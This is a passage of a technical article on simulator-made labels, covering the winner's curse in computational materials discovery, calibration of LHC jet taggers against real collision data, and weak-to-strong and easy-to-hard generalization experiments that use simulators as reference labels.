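| Number of candidates | Predicted advantage of the best | Expected true advantage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 172 meV | 138 meV | 34 meV |
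| 1,000 | 362 meV | 290 meV | 72 meV |
| 1,000,000 | 544 meV | 435 meV | 109 meV |

When a simulator ranks a million candidates, the expected error for the top-ranked one is more than twice the simulator's typical error, even though the simulator is right on average over all of them. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the general formula in a different setting, choosing among proposed changes to an AI system.

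In this example the top candidate is still the best choice, although the prediction for it is too optimistic. But a search can choose the wrong candidate if the simulator is less reliable for some kinds of chemistry. For example, two families of 1,000 candidates could have the same spread of true stabilities, but simulator errors of 50 meV in one and 200 meV in the other. The top-scoring candidate in the reliable family would score 362 meV and have a true stability of 290 meV. The search would instead pick the top-scoring candidate in the unreliable family, which would score 725 meV but have a true stability of only 145 meV.

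*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that this can happen even with a model that is accurate on average and passes the usual statistical checks. In its constructed example, the search moves to a region with little data and chooses an option that looks about as good as the best possible one but has no value. Recomputing the selected candidates with DFT can remove an emulator's favourable errors but not those of DFT itself.

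### What happened when laboratories tried to make them

The largest search of this kind is GNoME, from Google DeepMind, which Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) describe in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. Neural networks screened more than a billion candidate crystals, DFT calculations gave the energies of the promising ones, and the networks were then trained further on these results. The search found 381,000 new compounds on the convex hull, meaning that no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy.

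By the end, DFT calculations confirmed more than 80% of the structures that the networks predicted to be stable. This hit rate measures agreement with DFT. Merchant and colleagues also recomputed some of the results with the r²SCAN functional instead of PBE. Of the new compounds of two or three elements, 84% remained stable, so about one in six may have appeared stable only because of an error in PBE. This test would not detect errors common to both functionals.

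GNoME's predictions also had some experimental support. The project started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and 736 of its structures matched ones that experimenters had made independently. But nobody counted the GNoME compounds that chemists tried and failed to make, so the 736 matches don't give a success rate. The matched structures may also be unlike most of the predictions. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined a public sample of 5,000 GNoME structures and found that 96.4% had a combination of elements not found in any compound reported since 1980 in the ICSD, the main experimental database. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were at once new, credible and useful.

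A separate project at Berkeley used robots to try to make predicted compounds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* introduced the A-Lab, which mixes and heats powders, measures how the product scatters X-rays, and changes the recipe if the target hasn't formed. Its developers reported that it made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They judged two thirds of the claimed successes to be probably known compounds with disorder. A DFT calculation places a definite element at every position, so a prediction might have iron and chromium in a regular pattern. In the real crystal the two metals often mix at random, and if chemists already know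 that disordered version, making it again is not a discovery.

X-ray measurements can't always distinguish a regular arrangement of two elements from a random one. A regular arrangement adds peaks to the measurement, but these are very faint when the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material has to rule out known explanations, and that a good fit to the predicted structure isn't enough. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* later found close geometric matches in the ICSD for all 43 compounds in the dispute, including two made with human help. A close match can still differ in composition, so the match alone doesn't prove that a compound was known.

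In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, with four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The revised count includes partly disordered versions of a target, so the team and its critics are partly counting different things. The A-Lab can evidently make many of the compounds it aims for, or something close to them, but its results don't show that DFT searches find new compounds.

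A stricter test appeared in November 2026. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, took 34 three-element compounds on or near the hull in public databases and tried to make them by melting the elements together in an electric arc. The results were:

- Six formed a predicted lowest-energy structure.
- Two formed a different ordered structure with a slightly higher predicted energy.
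- Eleven formed a solid in which elements shared positions.
- Eleven separated into several compounds.
- Four gave products that the team could not identify.

Only three of the 34 were ordered compounds that nobody had reported before: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. The count is not exact, because X-rays could not show whether three of the solids classed as disordered were in fact ordered. Two of those three contain iron and cobalt, which are neighbours in the periodic table, and the extra peaks from ordering would be at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak.

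The databases also conflicted with one another. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. For Ti₂Pt₈Ge and Ti₂Pt₈Si, two databases differed by about 100 meV per atom, so at least one must be wrong by about 50 meV per atom or more.

Earlier tests that Di Gianluca and colleagues review had very different success rates. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood chemical family. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides but made none. Gautier's six purest products were at least 130 meV per atom more stable than their predicted competitors, about five times the median margin of the eight ordered compounds in the 2026 study. A prediction with a large margin is more likely to hold despite the errors that a search selects for, although the familiar chemistry probably also helped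 Gautier's group.

Other searches have produced real materials. Zhao (2026), in *Scholars use AI to predict superconducting materials*, reports that a Chinese team predicted 68,000 possible superconductors and made four new ones, the best of which superconducts below 6.5 K. This shows that the method can find superconductors, but four successes are little evidence about the other candidates. *Discovered Materials' Material Discovery Bench* tests language models on finding insulators for computer chips. All seven models found materials that passed its computational checks, but only one found a material with a plausible way to make it.

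### Learning from experiments

One remedy is to train on what chemists have made. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, trained a model to distinguish 49,318 compositions with an experimental record from 129,306 without one. Among held-out compositions, 76% of those the model classed as possible to make had a record, compared with 53% of those accepted by the usual rule, which is to accept anything within 50 meV per atom of the DFT hull. Both methods identified about 80% of the compositions that had been made.

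The model was then used to choose targets from 4.4 million computed structures. Of 24 samples, eight stuck to their crucibles and could not be analysed. Seven of the other 16 formed the target. Most of the seven were already known, though the database had marked some as purely theoretical. The result was still better than that of an earlier attempt with a model that used only chemical composition, which produced none of its nine targets.

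In the training labels, "no record" usually means that nobody has tried to make the compound or that nobody has reported the result, and only sometimes that the compound can't exist. Prein and colleagues point out that the 76% may therefore be too low. The missing records can also bias a model toward the kinds of chemistry that people have favoured in the past.

Di Gianluca and colleagues used experimental data more narrowly. They used a model trained on real compounds to estimate, from composition alone, how likely each target was to be disordered. They also required the target to lie below the hull and its structure to be stable against small movements of the atoms. Eight of the 11 targets that met all the criteria formed an ordered compound, and none of the other 23 did. New targets would give a fairer test. The team chose the criteria after seeing the results, so some of this success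 is probably a winner's curse of its own. Three of the eight ordered compounds had also been made before, and the disorder model's training data may have included them.

Force fields can learn from measurements too, but the training is less direct. A density isn't a label for any one arrangement of atoms, so the program has to simulate the material, compare the average density with experiment and adjust the force field. It can avoid rerunning the simulation after each small adjustment by reusing saved frames $x_i$ with new weights

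$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{E_{\text{new}}(x_i)-E_{\text{old}}(x_i)}{k_BT}\right)$$

where $E_{\text{old}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ are the energies before and after the adjustment, $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. A frame counts for more if the adjustment lowers its energy relative to the others.

Very different forces can give the same density, and a density measurement supplies only one number, whereas a DFT calculation supplies a force for every atom. Measurements are therefore more useful for correcting a force field already trained on DFT than for replacing DFT. Fitting to measurements can bring predictions closer to experiment than DFT does. For niobium, two older empirical force fields, which chemists usually fit partly to measured properties, give the elastic constant $C_{44}$ as 31 and 32 GPa, much closer to the measured 29 GPa than DFT's 20 GPa. But if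 $C_{44}$ was among the data used to fit them, this agreement shows only that the fit worked.

Labels from more accurate calculations are easier to use because they have the same form as ordinary DFT labels. In the earlier comparison of functionals, switching from PBE to r²SCAN labels roughly halved one force field's error against measured formation energies. But better energies would not solve the problem of disorder, because even an exact energy for an ordered crystal doesn't show whether that crystal will form.

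### Why chemistry has fewer checks

Chemists have to make each sample they use to test a model, whereas weather forecasters get millions of new measurements every day whether or not anyone wants to test one. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted each of their samples three to five times, and kept some at 1,000 °C for a week before measuring them again. Even the A-Lab's robots took 17 days to work through fewer than 60 targets, a tiny fraction of GNoME's 381,000.

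People also tend to choose compounds whose chemistry they understand, and which they can make from elements they have in stock, using methods their laboratory can carry out. Di Gianluca and colleagues, for example, needed compounds that could survive an arc furnace, and left some toxic and radioactive elements out of one of their lists. Failed attempts often go unreported, whereas weather stations, though also unevenly spread, report whether or not the forecast was right.

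The hardest problem is that the measurement often isn't of the quantity in the label. A thermometer measures almost the same thing that a temperature forecast predicts. A synthesis depends on energy, but also on temperature, time and the recipe. Hf₂MoIr, one of the 34 targets, is a good example. One database puts the ordered crystal 12 meV per atom below its competitors at absolute zero. In the experiment, molybdenum and iridium did not form the predicted pattern. Mixing two elements at random on half of a crystal's positions lowers its free energy by up to

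$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,k_BT\ln 2 \approx 38 \text{ meV per atom}$$

at 1,000 °C, and free energy, not energy alone, decides what is stable at that temperature. The random version may have won even if DFT's energy for the ordered crystal was exactly right. Its failure to form is therefore good evidence against the prediction that chemists could make it, but weak evidence against the DFT label.

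## Correcting simulator-trained classifiers with real collision data

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN, can't repeat a collision to measure it more carefully. They never learn the right answer to one of their most common questions for any real case, but they can measure how often their classifiers answer it correctly.

Jet classifiers predict which particle started a jet, a narrow spray of particles from a quark or gluon. Jets from bottom quarks (b-jets) matter most, because Higgs bosons and top quarks often decay to bottom quarks. A bottom quark quickly becomes part of a larger particle, a b-hadron, which typically travels a few millimetres to a few centimetres before it decays. Several tracks that meet at a point away from the collision are therefore a sign of a b-jet. But charm quarks leave similar traces, and a badly measured track can make an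 ordinary jet look like a b-jet, so nobody can label a real jet reliably by looking at it.

Physicists therefore train classifiers, called taggers, on simulated collisions. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) describes GN2, the current tagger for ATLAS, one of the LHC's large detectors. One program simulates the collision, another (usually Pythia) turns the quarks into sprays of particles, and a third, Geant4, simulates the detector's response. A jet is labelled a b-jet if the simulation's record contains a sufficiently energetic b-hadron near the jet's axis. GN2 was trained on about 260 million simulated jets. It takes in up to 40 tracks per jet and gives probabilities for bottom, charm, a tau lepton, or none of these (a light jet). Analysts combine the probabilities into one score and call a jet "tagged" if its score passes a chosen threshold. The 70% threshold tags 70% of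 the b-jets in simulated top-quark events.

These labels are exact, like those for the simulated universes, but real jets may differ from simulated ones. ATLAS considers it impractical to correct every badly simulated input, so it measures the errors in the tagger's output.

### From a control sample to a correction factor

A control sample is a set of real events whose composition physicists know from evidence other than the classifier. For b-jets, they use top quarks, which almost always decay to a bottom quark and a W boson. *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic $t\bar{t}$ events* (2026) describes how ATLAS did this with collisions from 2022 and 2023 ($t\bar{t}$ means a top quark and its antiparticle):

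1. Select events with exactly one electron, one muon of opposite charge and two jets. Pairs of top quarks often produce this combination, and the selection doesn't use the tagger.
2. Match each jet with the electron or muon that probably came from the same top quark, and compute the mass of each pair. Events where both masses are below 175 GeV are richest in b-jets, though even there both jets are b-jets in only about 58% of cases, according to the simulation. The remaining events help to show how many other jets the sample contains.
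3. Count how many jets fall in each range of the tagger's score, and fit the tagging rates and the mix of jets together.
4. Divide the measured rate for b-jets by the simulated rate. The result is called a scale factor.
5. Repeat the fit with other plausible simulations and detector settings, and use the changes in the result to estimate its uncertainty.

For example, suppose the tagger fires on 77% of simulated b-jets. A control sample contains 10,000 real jets, of which 8,000 are b-jets, and the tagger fires on 5,960 of them. If it also fires on 2% of the other 2,000 jets, those account for 40 tags. The measured efficiency and the scale factor are then

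$$\frac{5960-40}{8000} = 0.74, \qquad \frac{0.74}{0.77} = 0.96$$

The result depends heavily on the sample's composition. If the sample really contained 7,800 b-jets, the same count would give an efficiency of 76% and a factor of 0.985. An error of two percentage points in the composition would therefore hide more than half of the correction, so ATLAS fits the composition along with the efficiency.

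Analysts then use the factor as a weight. A simulated event with two tagged b-jets counts as 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92 of an event, so an expected count of 1,000 such events falls to about 920. If the factor has an uncertainty of 1% and the error is the same for both jets, the uncertainty on the total is about 18 events. Simulated b-jets that the tagger misses get a factor of 1.13, because it misses 26% of real b-jets and 23% of simulated ones.

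The correction changes how many tagged events analysts expect to see if their theory is right, but leaves the tagger and the scores it gives real jets unchanged.

### How large the corrections are

Charm jets and light jets need their own control samples. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) gives the usual size of the corrections for earlier ATLAS data. The table's last column shows how much GN2's tagging rates at the 70% and 85% thresholds change when Herwig or Sherpa replaces Pythia.

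| Jets | Source of the control sample | Correction from real data | Difference between simulation programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | top-quark decays | usually under 5% | 1–2% |
| Charm | W bosons from top quarks | up to 20% | up to 10% |
| Light | jets produced alongside a Z boson | up to 50% | up to about 4% |

For light jets, the simulation programs agree with one another far better than they agree with real collisions. Using the spread between programs as the error bar could make it more than ten times too small. A likely reason is that all the simulated events go through the same Geant4 model of the detector, so they share any error in it. The gap is similar in the newer data, where ATLAS's corrections for light jets that GN2 wrongly tags are mostly between 1.3 and 1.5.

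For b-jets in the newer data, the electron–muon measurement gives factors from 0.9 to 1.3, with a total uncertainty of about 1% at best. ATLAS also measured the factors in events where only one of the two W bosons decays to an electron or muon. *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in $t\bar{t}$ events* (2026) reports b-jet factors of 0.92 to 0.98 for the highest scores and 1.10 to 1.34 for jets that fail even the loosest threshold. The second range is further from 1 partly because few b-jets score that low, so a small change in their number is a large relative change. The two measurements agree, but both use top quarks, so their agreement might not reveal an error specific to top-quark events.

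The other W boson in these events often decays to a charm quark, which provides the charm jets. At the highest scores, their correction factors range from 1.07 to 1.74, so GN2 seems to mistake real charm jets for b-jets more often than the simulation predicts. But the evidence is weak, because the factor of 1.74 has an uncertainty of 32% and none of the four factors differs from 1 by more than about 1.5 times its uncertainty. The uncertainties are large partly because GN2 mistakes so few charm jets for b-jets that ATLAS has few to count.

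The simulation also affects the measurement, because ATLAS uses it to predict how jets of each type are distributed. The largest source of uncertainty is the choice of simulation program. Replacing Pythia with Herwig changes some b-jet factors by up to 26% and some charm factors by up to 13%. For high-scoring b-jets above 60 GeV, though, the combined uncertainties in simulating top-quark pairs contribute less than 1%. Because tagging rates differ between programs, ATLAS applies a further factor to events simulated with a different program from the one used to derive the corrections.

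Real collision data also confirm that GN2 is better than its predecessor, DL1d. In simulation, at the 70% threshold, DL1d wrongly tags charm jets more than 3 times as often as GN2 does, and light jets more than 1.6 times as often. After correction with real data, these factors are 3.5 and 1.8.

Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that ATLAS trained a larger tagger, with 86 million parameters, on 7.7 billion jets. It wrongly tags charm jets at a rate up to 1.8 times lower than the current 12-million-parameter model does. That gain applies to simulated jets, because measuring it requires labels, and the new tagger will need its own scale factors.

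### When the control sample is only similar

Sometimes there is no good control sample. When a Higgs boson moves very fast, the two bottom quarks from its decay end up in a single wide jet, and physicists can't collect a pure sample of such jets from real data. CMS, the LHC's other large general-purpose experiment, uses similar jets as stand-ins, which it calls proxy jets. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies* (2025) compares three kinds:

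- jets in which a gluon split into two bottom quarks, chosen by a second classifier to resemble Higgs jets
- jets from split gluons that contain a muon
- jets from fast Z bosons that decayed to two bottom quarks.

The three methods agree within their uncertainties, but the first generally gives larger factors than the second. CMS attributes this partly to the methods selecting different kinds of jet. The Z boson is probably the closest match to the Higgs, since it is also a heavy particle decaying to two quarks, but ordinary jets far outnumber those from Z bosons, and the uncertainties are larger.

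Better taggers make this problem worse. CMS's newer taggers are good at telling Higgs jets from jets produced by split gluons, which makes the gluon jets poorer stand-ins for Higgs jets.

Correction factors can also go out of date. CMS uses taggers to choose which collisions to record, and it trained some of them on simulations of an ideal detector, as planned for 2022. Radiation and hardware failures have since degraded the real detector, so *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026) checks these taggers against new collisions, most recently from 2024. CMS also tries to make its UParT tagger less sensitive to mistakes in the simulation by using adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately difficult inputs (*Physics Objects in CMS Run 3*, 2026).

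### What an average can hide

In the worked example, about 40 of the 5,960 tagged jets are not b-jets, but nobody can say which 40. The scale factor describes the tagger's average behaviour in the control sample, so it can't correct the classification of individual jets.

The same average can also have different causes. A factor of 0.96 could mean that, in real data, the tagger is slightly less likely to recognise each b-jet, or that it always misses an unusual kind that makes up 4% of the b-jets it should tag. If that kind made up 20% of those jets in another analysis, the right factor would be 0.80. Analysts normally assume that the factor doesn't depend on the process that produced the jet. Using separate factors for different ranges of momentum helps, but each one still averages over the jet's other properties.

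Some jets are outside the range of the control samples. ATLAS's electron–muon measurement covers momenta from 20 to 400 GeV, while GN2's training data go up to 6,000 GeV because they include simulated decays of a hypothetical heavy particle. A search for such a particle may need to tag jets at 2,000 GeV. Extending the correction factor that far is risky because tagging gets much harder at high momentum. At one threshold, the tagger accepts 70% of b-jets in simulated top-quark events but only 30% of b-jets above 250 GeV from the heavy particle.

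Scale factors also apply only to the thresholds for which physicists measured them. The ATLAS paper on transportation maps removes this restriction for b-jets by correcting the tagger's output probabilities directly. A neural network shifts the probabilities of each simulated b-jet so that their overall distribution matches the one in real collision data. Many different shifts would achieve this, and ATLAS chooses the one that changes the simulation least because the simulation has already been tuned using earlier measurements.

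With this correction, the simulation matched real data at all four standard thresholds and for the more complicated selections in a search for Higgs decays to charm quarks. But ATLAS made these comparisons in the same kind of top-quark events used to derive the correction, so they don't show that the correction works for other processes. Unlike the usual method, this one also can't yet fit the mix of jets at the same time as the correction.

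### Wrong simulators in simulation-based inference

Scale factors work because a tag is a yes-or-no answer and physicists can count tags in thousands of similar events. Simulation-based inference often estimates a simulator's settings from a single set of observations, with no control sample whose correct settings are known. Simulation-based calibration can't replace that sample, because its test cases are simulated.

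Scientists can check whether the real observations resemble any that the simulator produces. Suppose a network estimates a throwing angle from the average and spread of 20 throw distances. The simulated wind is too steady, so the simulated spread never exceeds 1 m, but the real throws average 13 m with a spread of 3 m. The network's training data contained no such combination, so its answer is an extrapolation.

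Kelly and Frazier (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, address this by first giving more weight to training simulations that resemble the real observations, so that extreme simulations don't spoil the fit. They then train a version of the network designed to tolerate a mismatch. In two synthetic examples and one real one, the combination was more stable and accurate than standard methods and gave more reliable uncertainties. It would probably not catch the constant satellite offset described earlier.

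*Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) presents a test for detecting a wrong simulator and a method whose error bars remain valid when the simulator is wrong. The error bars are for the settings that bring the simulator closest to reality, which may not be the true settings. For O'Hagan's machine with friction, an interval around the best-fitting efficiency of 0.565 could be valid in this sense and still exclude the true value of 0.65.

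## Testing easy-to-hard generalization with simulator labels

While physicists correct their jet taggers to get answers that are true of real collisions, researchers who run easy-to-hard experiments need simulators to supply answers for the hard cases that people can't label.

### Weak-to-strong experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people could train models more capable than themselves. They put a small language model in the place of the person:

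1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained the same large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. This is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

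$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

With accuracies of 60% for the supervisor, 75% for the student and 80% for the ceiling, PGR is 0.75.

The models came from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. It was usually about 0.1 for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Reinforcing the student's confident predictions during training, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the size gap between supervisor and student was largest.

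Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already knows much of what it needs from pretraining, so the labels only have to draw it out. The effect of mistakes in the labels also depends on whether they are noise or bias. Students largely ignored random mistakes, but when the experimenters wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, which made copying it trivial, PGR fell to 0.002.

They also tried training models on easy cases with correct labels. Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how people perform on them. Models trained only on easy puzzles (rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300) often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than the same models without this training.

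Later results are mixed. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to sort questions by difficulty, then trained on one tenth of each dataset at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring tenths and sometimes made the model worse on questions that were much easier or harder. An earlier study by Hase and colleagues, which they review, had found that training on easy data worked almost as well as training on hard data. Part of the conflict may come from how researchers measure difficulty, because human ratings hardly correlated with the model-based ones in most of the datasets.

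A student can also do worse than its supervisor, which makes PGR negative. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports this for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, in tests where the supervisor labeled images unlike those it was trained on.

### Using a simulator as the answer key

Burns and colleagues could compute PGR because they had correct labels for every task. For problems that nobody can solve, a simulator that needs a lot of compute could provide the reference labels, while experts or a simulator that needs little compute label the easy cases. No published experiment seems to combine a weak supervisor, reference labels from a simulator and a PGR, but several have tried parts of this design.

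The design would address two weaknesses that Burns and colleagues acknowledge in their own. First, their student models were poor at imitating the supervisor's mistakes, whereas future models may be very good at imitating human mistakes. A low-compute simulator's bias should be easy to learn, so it would be a tougher test. Second, their students' pretraining data may have included the answers. Ordinary text contains few energies of 100-atom molecules, though a force field pretrained on millions of DFT labels could have the same problem.

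### A chemistry version

Alkanes are chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached. An experimenter could treat chains of 2 to 6 carbons as easy and chains of 7 to 13 as hard. They would label the short chains with a fast, rough quantum method and train a large force field on those labels. They would then label the long chains with compute-intensive DFT calculations, using some for the test and others to train the ceiling model. A chemist with a table of bond strengths could label the energies in place of the rough method, but not the forces.

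This changes two things at once, the quality of the labels and the length of the molecules. Training another copy of the network on DFT labels for the short chains would separate them. Suppose the force errors on long chains were:

| | Error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|
| Rough method (supervisor) | 200 |
| Network trained on rough labels for short chains (student) | 120 |
| Network trained on DFT labels for short chains | 60 |
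| Network trained on DFT labels for long chains (ceiling) | 40 |

PGR would be (200 − 120)/(200 − 40) = 0.5. Of the remaining 80 meV/Å gap between student and ceiling, 60 would come from the poor labels and 20 from training only on short chains.

Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, tested easy-to-hard generalization without a weak supervisor, using DFT labels throughout. Most force fields generalized well to longer alkanes but did much worse when molecules combined familiar pieces in new ways. In one task, models trained mainly on alcohols and aldehydes had to predict carboxylic acids, whose end group combines features of both. The best network trained from scratch had force errors more than 10 times as large as on familiar molecules, and energy errors more than 100 times as large. A good PGR on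 chain length would therefore not show that a model handles hard molecules in general.

Pretrained force fields did not consistently beat networks trained from scratch. Before any further training, one pretrained force field had similar errors on the supposedly familiar and unfamiliar molecules. Nourollah and colleagues think this is because its pretraining data covered both groups.

Gawkowski, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Atomistic Learning*, came closer to the full design. They trained force fields on small clusters, typically of 15 water molecules, and tested them on bulk ice. They treated an existing force field, MACE-OFF-23, as the truth. It runs fast enough to compute the "true" density and structure of the ice, which more accurate quantum methods can't do in a reasonable time. They used a second force field, trained on PBE, as the low-compute reference.

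When the labels included forces, the best training method needed only 100 clusters to get the density to within 1%. Without forces, the models had low energy errors but large force errors, and they gave the wrong lengths for oxygen-hydrogen bonds. Two of the training methods also tended to reproduce the bias of the reference method that took less compute. An experiment that scored only energies would have missed these problems, which is a particular risk if chemists supply the easy labels.

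### A weather version

For weather, the task could be to predict a tropical cyclone's maximum wind speed two days ahead. The easy cases would be weak and moderate storms with labels from a coarse reanalysis, and the hard cases would be Category 5 storms, where predictions would be scored against the output of a simulator with a 3 km grid.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a model trained on weaker storms can forecast stronger ones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024). They trained copies of FourCastNet on ERA5 with all Category 3–5 cyclones removed, either worldwide or from one ocean basin, and tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. All the copies forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so an average score would not have revealed that storms were missing from the training data. The copy trained without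 strong cyclones from any basin made the poor Category 5 forecasts described earlier. However, training on strong storms in one basin seemed to improve forecasts in another.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports more successful generalization. Its rainstorm generator was trained without the most extreme storms but still produced many in the excluded range. Generating storms is easier than forecasting them, because a generator does not have to predict which storm will come next.

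Climate researchers already test models against simulator output, in what they call pseudo-reality or perfect-model experiments. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (2026) tests models that add local detail to coarse climate simulations. In one experiment, the models train on a regional simulator's output for 1961–1980, and the benchmark scores them on the same simulator's output for 2041–2060. The simulator thus provides labels for years that nobody can observe yet. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), models trained only on the past can underestimate future climate change in this benchmark, and adding warmer climates to the training data helps.

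Because storm records exist for cyclones, an experimenter could compute PGR twice, once against the simulation and once against the records. Suppose a storm's strongest wind is really 60 m/s, but the reanalysis gives 45 and the fine simulation gives 55. (These errors are close to the averages in the North Pacific comparison with ERA5.) The supervisor predicts 45, and a ceiling model trained on the fine simulations predicts 55. A student that correctly predicts 60 and a student that predicts 50 are both 5 m/s from the simulation, so both have a PGR of 0.5. Measured against the real storm, the first student's PGR is 1.5 and the second's is still 0.5.

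### How simulator errors distort PGR

The effect is easiest to see in an example with 1,000 yes-or-no cases, where the simulator is wrong on 100. The student predicts the true outcome every time, and the ceiling model has learned to reproduce the simulator's answers exactly. The supervisor agrees with the simulator on 70% of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the simulator's.

| | Agreement with the simulator | True accuracy |
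|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 75% |
| Student | 90% | 100% |
| Ceiling | 100% | 90% |
| PGR | 0.67 | 1.67 |

The supervisor is right on 675 of the 900 cases where the simulator is right and on 75 of the 100 where the simulator is wrong, so its true accuracy is 75%. It agrees with the simulator on 700 cases, the 675 where both are right and the 25 where both are wrong. Measured against the simulator's labels, the student closed two thirds of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, but by true accuracy it did better than the ceiling.

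Simulator errors don't always have this effect. If a simulator is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, and a model with true accuracy $p$ makes unrelated mistakes, the two agree on a share

$$p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If this held for the supervisor, student and ceiling, $\varepsilon$ would cancel from the differences in PGR, and the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ would cancel from the ratio. The measured PGR would then be correct, apart from chance. In the table, all the distortion comes from the ceiling, which was trained on the simulator's labels and learned its mistakes. A ceiling that was trained on correct labels and was always right would have agreed with the simulator on 90% of cases, giving a PGR of 1 by either measure. But the experimenter doesn't have correct labels for the hard cases.

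The supervisor and student may also share the simulator's mistakes, especially if the supervisor is a program that uses similar formulas but less computation. If the three agreement rates are the same and we don't know which mistakes overlap, the true PGR could be anywhere from 0 to 2. It is 2 if neither repeats any of the simulator's 100 mistakes, and 0 if the student repeats all of them and the supervisor repeats none, since both are then right on 80% of cases.

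### Predicting the program and predicting nature

These problems don't arise if the task is to predict the program's output, which is then correct by definition. The student in the table really did get 100 cases wrong under that definition. The experimenter still has to keep the program's version and settings constant, because two sets of DFT labels made with the same functional can differ. The easy and hard labels must also have the same target. If chemists label small molecules from laboratory data and a DFT program labels the large ones, the student learns to predict laboratory results but is graded on predicting DFT output.

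Experiments on predicting a simulator's output can teach a good deal about training. Choudhary, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Generating Multi-Difficulty PDE Data for Few-Shot Neural PDE Solvers*, graded simulated fluid flows by how long a conventional solver took on them. Flows with no obstacles were easy, for example, and flows around several were hard. Models trained only on easier flows did poorly on hard ones. When hard flows made up 10% of the 800 training examples, one pretrained model's error fell by about 96%, almost to that of a model trained only on hard flows. Two other networks improved by only about 6% in one of the settings. The models were tested against the solver's output, so this comparison doesn't depend on whether the solver matches real water.

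Such experiments can also show which scores to distrust. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an ocean emulator on a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago. During training, better standard scores did not guarantee better results on the ancient climate.

It is less clear how far these lessons extend beyond simulators. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses training AI systems on research tasks that people can judge, then trusting them on tasks that people can't. It recommends better ways to evaluate the hard tasks, so that researchers can check whether the training carried over. Simulators allow this check only for questions with a definite computed answer. A training method that works for predicting molecular forces may fail for judging a research plan.

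*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy on simulator-made mechanics questions has a rank correlation of 0.79 with their accuracy on International Physics Olympiad mechanics problems. Olympiad problems mostly use the same idealised pulleys and springs as the simulator questions, though, so this is little evidence about real machines.

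Predicting nature, rather than a simulator's output, requires measurements. A recent chemistry result shows how much the two tasks can differ. Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?*, trained a force field for malonaldehyde, a small molecule in which a hydrogen atom moves between two oxygens. Its labels came from three density functionals that differed only in their fraction of exact exchange. The network took that fraction as an input, so the team could run it at values absent from the training data. They used two coupled-cluster energies to choose the best value, 0.455.

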